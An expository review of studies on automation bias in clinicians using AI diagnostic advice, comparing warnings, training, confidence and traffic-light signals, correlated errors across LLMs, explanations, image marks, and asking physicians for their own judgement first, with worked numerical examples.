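Few published experiments have tested warnings or short lessons on qualified physicians. The closest is a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), in which 92 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to both breasts in 15 mammography examinations. The radiologists could click to see a suggested category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories.

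The researchers divided the radiologists between two studies, one of which varied how much explanation came with the suggestions. In the other, some radiologists first watched a video in which experts on medical AI described its pitfalls and limitations. Others saw a video about its benefits, a video covering both, or no video. The radiologists' answers followed the suggestions, right and wrong, whichever video they had seen, and the researchers concluded that the videos had a limited effect. The seven groups across the two studies averaged 13 radiologists each, so only a large effect would have been easy to detect. The warning video was also about medical AI in general, so it gave the radiologists little help in deciding which of the 30 suggestions to doubt.

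In a larger trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes with two possible diagnoses each. After the student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could then switch. Half the students saw a prominent warning with the message: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

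Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. This may reflect more careful thought, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

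The researchers wrote each vignette in this trial to fit both diagnoses, so none of the advice was clearly wrong. The trial therefore measured whether a warning makes students less willing to change their minds, and it doesn't prove that warnings can't stop physicians from following wrong advice. The students were already very unwilling to change their minds. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they gave ChatGPT a weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students trusted ChatGPT too little for a warning to lower their trust much further.

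There is less evidence on training. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, used an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that they noticed its influence but didn't know whether it had helped. Every student heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether it prevented any errors. The 2025 trial in Pakistan has the same limitation, since all the physicians received 20 hours of training. Seeded errors still lowered their scores.

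### Stated error rates, tested on lay people

The most detailed recent tests of warnings come from three experiments on people without medical training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked participants to imagine that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common in the picture. Participants classified 60 pictures, each with a simulated AI's label above it, then 25 more without labels. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on pictures with the same mix of colours.

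The first experiment compared two ways of stating the same error rate. Some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never saw AI advice.

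| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors on the pictures the AI got wrong, first 60 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

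In the last row, "the pictures the AI got wrong" means pictures with the same mix of colours, since this group had no AI.

The benefit seen in the first two experiments almost disappeared in the third, which was a direct repeat of the second. People who had read the warning made errors on about a third of these pictures, while people working without the AI made hardly any. The warning may have had a delayed benefit, though the evidence is weak. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without the warning kept making the AI's mistake on 24% of such pictures, compared with 15% for people who had seen the warning and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant.

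Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right, but their evidence is weak. In the first experiment, the group told the error rate differed significantly only from the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The gap between the two wordings, 13% against 20%, could easily be chance. Vicente and Matute also describe earlier work by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings. Stating the error rate is easy, so a designer with a reliable figure may as well do it, but shouldn't expect much effect.

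This task also strongly favoured a warning. Participants could check the AI by looking at the picture, and almost anyone who ignored it would get the answer right, so rejecting correct advice did no harm. That is rarely true in diagnosis. Kim and Song found that people who saw either figure accepted fewer recommendations than people who saw no figure. In another study that Vicente and Matute cite, people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

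The participants' guesses about the AI match what Skitka saw in the flight simulator. People in the first experiment who got no figure made the most errors, even though they estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias, but these participants' fairly accurate expectations didn't help them.

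### Why a constant reminder carries no information

A reminder that appears every time cannot help a physician decide which advice to doubt. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the advice is wrong, given the reminder = odds beforehand × (share of wrong advice that carries the reminder ÷ share of right advice that carries it)

If every piece of advice carries the reminder, it appears on 100% of the wrong advice and 100% of the correct advice. The ratio of these shares is 1, so seeing the reminder doesn't change the odds that the advice is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, displaying "Verify" on the screen leaves that rate at 5%. The physician learns something only on first seeing the reminder, and only if they didn't already know that the AI could be wrong.

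A constant reminder could still work if it gets physicians to look at the case and they can find the AI's error in the time available. But if it only makes them more doubtful, they will reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Suppose they reject an extra 10 percentage points of each, and the AI is right 95% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions about how often physicians then find the right answer, they would correct 3 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce about 28. Under those same assumptions, general doubt adds more errors than it corrects once the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

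A reminder is informative when it appears more often on wrong advice than on right advice. Suppose 5% of all advice is wrong, and the software shows the reminder on 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 125 carry the reminder and 30 of those are wrong. That is about one in four, compared with one in twenty for all advice, so physicians have much more reason to check when they see the reminder. However, the other 20 wrong pieces of advice carry no reminder, and physicians who come to trust it may check those even less than before.

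Such a reminder needs some signal about the individual case. The signal could be the AI's confidence, or any fact that makes a check worthwhile, even if it doesn't predict whether the advice is wrong. For example, software that suggests a drug dose could show a reminder only when the patient's kidney function has changed since the test result the AI used, and display the old and new values side by side. The physician would then know why to check the dose and could judge it in seconds.

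The effort of checking matters as much as the timing. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the advice less effort than accepting it blindly, and the same probably applies to reminders. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Low effort isn't sufficient, however, since Skitka's students followed about half the wrong directives even though the correct gauges were on the same screen.

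Training could also be more specific than it has been in these medical studies. The lesson that worked in the flight simulator covered the errors the students were about to face and how to avoid each one. A hospital could similarly show physicians real cases in which its own AI was wrong and have them find the mistake. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining teaching on AI's limits with practice cases and a faculty-led discussion. This is reasonable, but their study did not test whether it reduces errors. The flight experiment also does not show how long the lesson's effect lasts, because the students began flying right after it.

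A reminder meant to catch findings the AI misses has to be triggered by the task rather than the AI's advice, for instance by appearing whenever a physician is about to sign a report. It also has to be specific. A radiologist told to "check for missed findings" would have to repeat the whole reading, while a line stating that the AI does not assess the lymph nodes identifies one place to check. None of these studies tested such a reminder. It would be the same on every case and would help only with findings the AI is not designed to detect. It would not have helped with the cancers the AI failed to mark in the British mammography study, because the AI was designed to detect them.

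## Confidence scores and colour signals shown beside the advice

Software can show how likely each piece of advice is to be right, using a percentage, a colour or a mark on an image, so that the warning varies from case to case. The most direct trial of nudging physicians to verify AI advice tested a traffic-light signal shown beside diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who saw the signal scored higher. It is less clear which part of the display helped them, and whether it would still help in a clinic where most of the advice is right.

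### The traffic-light trial

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues, the Pakistani group behind the 2025 seeded-error trial, posted the results of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to work through six vignettes with or without the nudge. Physicians in both groups could choose whether to open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

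According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, every physician needed at least ten hours of training in using an LLM, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating the output. They worked in a supervised session of about 75 minutes and saw the vignettes in random order. They all read the same prepared text on a website rather than chatting with ChatGPT themselves, so that skill at prompting could not affect the scores.

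When physicians in the nudge group opened a recommendation, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions at the top, which the researchers included to remind them that the model makes mistakes. Below it, next to the recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. Both were based on the average of confidence ratings that three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

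Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT gets 80% of the test questions right. The rule then works like this:

| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 55% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 55% | 85% | Orange |
| 85%, 85%, 85% | 85% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The second and third rows look identical to the physician, even though one model's confidence is very low in the second row. Averaging hides a single low score, which may be the most useful information a panel of models can offer. The cut-off for red also depends on ChatGPT's score on the test questions. If that score were 95%, an average of 85% would produce a red light instead of an orange one.

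The scoring system gave the most weight to the final diagnosis. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces trial records, lists the rules. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and earned one point for every plausible diagnosis and every correct finding. The diagnosis they considered most likely earned 18 points if it was the most accurate answer and 9 if it was reasonable. Good next steps earned up to three more points. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group marked the answers, and the researchers converted each total to a percentage.

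The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). That is about half of the 14-point gap caused by seeded errors in the same researchers' 2025 trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians. The gain could come from a few physicians avoiding a wrong final diagnosis or from many physicians listing slightly better evidence. The researchers registered the accuracy of the top diagnosis as a secondary outcome, which can help distinguish between these explanations.

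### Where the gain could have come from

Physicians in the nudge group saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Other evidence suggests that the benchmark figure contributed little. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, stating an error rate had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but participants still deferred to it less often than that record justified. They could have scored roughly 76% by copying its answers, if it performed as usual, but they got only 49.8% right after seeing them. Participants who were more confident at first were less likely to adopt an AI answer that conflicted with their own.

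The light probably mattered more, but it both drew attention to particular cases, as a nudge should, and gave physicians new information, since a red light meant that other LLMs doubted the diagnosis. A physician would want to know that however it was displayed. The control group got no second opinion in any form, so testing whether the colour helped would require a third group that read the same ratings as plain text. If physicians did as well with the plain text, a hospital should spend its money on better checking and worry less about how the screen looks.

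The nudge may also have worked without making physicians check the advice more closely. Physicians saw it only after opening a recommendation. Some who saw the benchmark figure or a red light on their first case may have left later recommendations closed and solved those cases alone, which would protect them from seeded errors just as well. Physicians who saw warning lights may also have guessed that the researchers had planted mistakes. Since both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether nudged physicians did better than they would have without AI.

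The size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval implies that a trial this precise would detect a true difference of nine points only about four times in five, and smaller differences less often. Small trials that do find an effect tend to overestimate it, because an underestimate would often have missed statistical significance. The trial recruited 72 physicians against a registered target of 50. This made the estimate more precise, which is purely an advantage if the researchers chose the larger number before looking at any results. All the evidence about wrong advice comes from three planted errors, and other errors might have been easier or harder for the checking models to detect.

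Most importantly for a hospital, half the advice was wrong. The published abstract reports only an average difference of 7.6 points, which can hide very different effects on right and wrong advice. If that figure weights all six vignettes equally, each row of this table is consistent with it. The last column applies each row's effects to a clinic where one suggestion in ten is wrong.

| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with right advice | Average when half is wrong | Average when a tenth is wrong |
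|---|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +5.2 points | +7.6 | +5.7 |
| +15.2 points | None | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 | −2.3 |

The outcome in the first row is possible because a green light might stop physicians from rejecting sound advice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave a good AI too little weight on average, so a signal showing when to trust it could have helped them. In the third row, the nudge made physicians generally suspicious, and a clinic that adopted it would get worse results than before.

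### How many errors arrive under a green light

Even a good colour signal leaves some wrong advice looking safe. Suppose a simplified signal with only two colours is shown beside 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and it marks 70 of the wrong suggestions and 90 of the 900 right ones in red. The other 30 wrong suggestions would appear in the safe colour.

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
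| Wrong suggestions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Right suggestions | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 44% | 3.6% | 10% |

A red suggestion is about twelve times as likely to be wrong as a green one, so the colour is a strong guide to which suggestions need checking. But more than half of red suggestions are right, and a physician who rejects them all will lose 90 good suggestions to avoid 70 bad ones. The sensible response to red is to work the case up properly, and a label such as "about 4 in 10 suggestions like this are wrong" might convey that better than the colour alone.

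Thirty wrong suggestions are shown with a green light. Without the light, physicians would have assumed a one-in-ten chance of error in these cases. With it, the chance is about one in 28, so checking seems even less worthwhile. These 30 errors are also likely to be the hardest to spot, since the method that sets the colour failed to detect them.

The same light would look much better in a trial where half the suggestions were wrong. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, it would turn red for 350 of 500 wrong suggestions and 50 of 500 right ones, so 87.5% of the red suggestions would be wrong. Physicians in such a trial would quickly learn that red suggestions are usually wrong, but in the clinic they would find that most red lights are false alarms and might start to ignore them.

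Whether the light helps overall depends on how much less physicians check under green. Suppose that without a light they catch 30 of 100 wrong suggestions, and that the light marks 70 of the 100 red and 30 green. If they catch 60% of the errors marked red and 15% of those marked green, they catch about 47 in total. At these catch rates, the light helps only if it marks more than a third of the wrong suggestions red. Below that, the errors missed because of false reassurance outnumber the extra errors caught because of the warnings.

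### Errors that several models share

Using several models to check the advice works best if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 30% of errors, independently of the others, all three will miss the same error only 2.7% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, the second and third models add nothing and the figure stays at 30%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers on standard tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Some of these pairs were closely related, but a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors. As models improve, a clinic should see fewer wrong suggestions, but other models may be worse at detecting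 those that remain.

Models from rival companies can also give the same wrong answer with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence, which would push the colour towards green in a traffic-light scheme. The sample is small, and not all the comparisons were statistically significant.

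*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a larger comparison from law, found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote sometimes discarded a correct answer. Averaging confidence ratings can lose a correct minority view in the same way.

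All three studies had models answer questions. The models behind the traffic light had an easier task because they only judged existing answers, and a model may detect a mistake in review that it would have made when answering. None of the three studies tested this possibility.

Shared errors could undo the benefit in the worked example. Suppose the checking models make so many of the same mistakes as the advising model that they mark only 30 of the 100 wrong suggestions red, while still marking 90 right ones red. Then 8% of green suggestions are wrong, hardly better than the 10% that physicians faced without a light. If physicians relax their checking of green suggestions as much as before, they will catch 28 or 29 errors, slightly fewer than the 30 they caught with no light.

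The trial in Pakistan used errors that people had inserted into the advice, which LLMs that can solve the case have a good chance of noticing. In a hospital, wrong advice comes from cases the AI got wrong by itself, which other LLMs are also likely to get wrong. The trial could not reveal this problem. GPT-5.1, one of the three checking models, was also rating its own advice. That did little harm when people had inserted the errors, but if the errors were GPT-5.1's own, the model that made the mistake would also help rate it. The colour signal probably separated right from wrong advice better in the trial than it would in practice.

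A hospital can reduce the overlap between the LLM's mistakes and those of the check by using a check that does not rely on another LLM. For example, a program can compare a proposed drug with the patient's recorded allergies. The program will also make mistakes, such as when the record is incomplete, but there is no reason to expect them to coincide with the LLM's. However, such checks cover only narrow questions, and no simple rule can judge a whole diagnosis.

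### What people do with a confidence score

A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten suggestions with that score are right. Researchers call such a score calibrated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so many of their confident predictions are wrong. The same paper cites research in which AI advice with confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy more than advice without them. A hospital can check calibration on its own past cases by grouping suggestions by score or colour and counting how many in each group were wrong.

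People respond to an AI's confidence score even when it is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw an AI's advice and then rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. This difference was modest, but larger than the one between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, which changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

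Experts who can see an AI's uncertainty scores can still accept wrong advice. In a small study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), they agreed with incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses. When the experts were then shown what the AI was uncertain about, they became less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, as intended. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which correspond to errors under a green light. In four instances, an expert became more confident in the wrong prediction, each time explaining that they were unsure about the same things as the AI.

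A display of uncertainty may lead physicians to check less. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes a test in which nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the software also displayed its uncertainty, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the residents, from 2.8 to 3.7. These measures can't show whether physicians spent the saved time on the areas marked uncertain, as they should, or took the display as a sign that the system was trustworthy and relaxed, which would worsen automation bias.

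*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's marks and suspicion level. When they changed the category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI. The paper suggests that this may reflect passive reassurance, without a fresh look at the image, and a green light beside the advice invites the same reaction.

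Designers also have to choose how much detail to show. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore complicated displays of uncertainty and read the output as simply correct or incorrect. A traffic light is easy to read, but it encourages that mistake because people already know that green means go. One alternative, which none of these studies tested, is to show a warning on risky cases and nothing on the rest. Physicians may still come to treat the absence of a warning as approval, but the software would not label a wrong suggestion as safe.

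### Withholding doubtful advice

If software can identify doubtful suggestions, it could withhold them instead of colouring them red. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI that answers questions about medical images, proposes this for AI that advises clinicians, on the grounds that every suggestion takes time to verify and a confident wrong one may bias the clinician. The AI would show a suggestion only when its confidence was reasonably high. As an illustration, the researchers set the cut-off at 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

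In the worked example, withholding the 160 red suggestions would remove 70 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Under the assumptions used earlier, physicians working alone would find the right answer in 60% of the cases with wrong suggestions and 70% of those with right ones, or 105 of the 160 cases. If they accepted every red suggestion without checking, they would be right in only 90. Withholding therefore produces 15 more correct answers per 1,000 cases than blind acceptance. It produces fewer than showing the suggestions to physicians who examine them carefully and can tell which are sound, so the choice depends on how physicians respond to a red signal.

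Withholding suggestions does not eliminate errors among those marked green, since the 840 suggestions that remain still include the 30 wrong ones. The software must also show when it has withheld a suggestion and why, because in a system that flags problems, a physician could easily take an empty panel to mean there is nothing to find.

### Explanations as a signal

Many systems give reasons alongside their advice, and physicians can use the quality of the reasoning as a rough guide to whether the advice is right. The format of the explanation seems to matter a great deal. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group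 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither removed GPT-4's mistakes nor added any.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
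|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. The most striking result is that radiologists often followed a wrong diagnosis when it headed a list of five. The researchers suggest that a list of five feels complete, so radiologists choose from it and stop looking for anything else. Adding "other possibilities" to the screen to encourage checking may therefore discourage it, even though a ranked list reminds doctors of alternatives and resembles how they are taught to think.

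Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list, but not with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in the step-by-step and bare-diagnosis groups. Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason in steps. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left out many informative cases. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, so rejecting good advice meaningfully reduced their accuracy on these cases.

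An explanation is also a poor signal of an error when the same model produced both. In the step-by-step group, no wrong diagnosis came with a correct explanation, because the model writes its reasoning to lead up to its answer. A physician who looks for a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer will rarely find one. It is more useful to compare the reasoning with the scan or the patient's record, for instance to check whether a finding the AI cites is there.

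### Marks on an image

For scans, the most common signal is a box or outline around the suspicious area. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment that compared this signal with a less direct explanation, using an earlier kind of AI advice. In the experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a box around the relevant part of the image or similar images from past patients.

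| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw a box decided faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers warned that trusting advice this quickly could lead to automation bias. On average, the box raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. Based on these averages, it would improve overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. Neither format did much to protect physicians from wrong advice, and those who received it answered correctly about one time in four.

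A box directs attention to one place, which creates a different risk when the disease is somewhere else or the AI has marked nothing. In the British eye-tracking study of ten mammogram readers, described earlier, readers missed many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the mammogram was normal. The eye-tracking data support this interpretation, though the changes were tiny. AuntMinnie reports that on the cancers the AI had missed, each fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot) lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 seconds without it. This difference is too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself. Readers probably also dismissed faint abnormalities because the AI had not marked them.

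Wrong marks did less harm, possibly in part because of the scores beside them. The software marked every region it rated 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100, and showed readers the rating. On one normal mammogram, it marked two regions at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something suspicious on it when they read it without the AI, but only two did so with the AI. The readers may have taken the low ratings as evidence that nothing was seriously wrong. One case can't establish this, and some readers may have judged the image differently the second time regardless of the ratings.

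Lowering the threshold so that the software marks more regions would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but the researchers advised against adding marks because they were associated with slower reading. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none. Some of that difference may have arisen because mammograms with many marks were harder to read anyway. But a screening reader who gets through hundreds of mammograms in a session would notice even part of the delay, and each additional false mark would give the reader another reason to dismiss later marks.

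## Asking for the physician's own judgement before showing the AI's

A confidence figure, a traffic light or a box on a scan appears alongside the AI's answer, so the physician judges the case with that answer already in mind. A physician-first design avoids this by having the physician record a diagnosis before the software reveals anything.

The main reason to ask for the physician's judgement first is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A physician who sees "pneumonia" at the top of the screen starts from that diagnosis and looks for reasons to move away from it, instead of starting from the symptoms. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that medical professionals' judgements shifted towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate. Time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect, and experience seemed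 to weaken it.

An early answer from the AI can also draw attention away from what only the physician knows. The working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without the AI, the history improved their readings most in the cases where it mattered most. With the AI's predictions on the same screen, that pattern reversed. The radiologists worked just as hard, but they looked at the history less and stayed closer to the AI's predictions. Some of this was reasonable, since a precise reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as was justified under the researchers' statistical benchmark.

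### Disagreement as a warning

Physician-first order also produces useful information. Suppose a physician working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, an AI does so in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's own answer right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Physician's own answer wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
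| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The physician and the AI disagree in 260 cases. The AI is wrong in 80 of those (31%), but in only 20 of the 740 cases where they agree (just under 3%). Disagreement is therefore a case-specific warning, unlike a fixed reminder, and it needs no extra model. If the physician sees the AI's answer first and drifts towards it, many of these disagreements never appear. Neither order reveals the 20 mistakes that the physician and the AI share, and in practice there would be more of them.

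The physician still has to work out which answer is right. In this example, a physician who never changes an answer gets 800 cases right, the same as without the AI, and one who always switches gets 900, the same as the AI alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians kept 65% of their right answers when the LLM was wrong, and switched to its answer in 64% of the cases where they were initially wrong and it was right. At those rates, the physician in the example would get about 887 cases right, much better than working alone but slightly worse than copying the AI.

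### Experiments that changed the order

Researchers first tested the idea on lay people. The 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others got one of the three forcing designs (answer first, wait or click).

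When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with a forcing design. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 27% of the time with a forcing design. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting or clicking.

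The forcing designs did not improve overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with a forcing design and 56% without one. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among high scorers, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard. However, both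 groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, the easier half of the task, so the conclusion depends on counting only fully correct answers.

Experts responded similarly, but less strongly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then clicked to reveal the AI's results and could change their minds. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings among radiologists who saw its results at once and 89% among those who answered first. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent from any given X-ray, and both the radiologists and the AI usually recognised this. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they saw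 its results at once and 65% if they had answered first.

The flags had a clear effect on radiologists' answers. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold had almost the same evidence behind them. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered first marked 25% and 40%.

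This table compares accuracy in the two studies. The radiologists' figures cover only the findings on which experts were expected to agree most.

| Study | Order | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (finding the ingredient) | Suggestion shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| | Any forcing design | about 67% | 27% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI shown at once | 96% | 62% |
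| | Radiologist answered first | 94% | 66% |

In both studies, people who had to think first did better on the AI's mistakes and slightly worse on its correct answers. Taken at face value, these results suggest the forcing designs would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time, and answering first would help the radiologists only if their AI was right less than two-thirds of the time. The AI in the veterinary study was right on 94% of all findings. These thresholds are rough because the differences among the radiologists were barely larger than their margins of error.

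Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also called the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw its results at once, although that difference was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tend not to revisit finished work because doing so takes effort.

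When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the order made almost no difference: 67% of answers agreed with the AI if the radiologists saw its results from the start, and 65% if they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings carefully in either order. If so, asking for their judgement first would prevent fewer errors on the findings where errors do the most harm.

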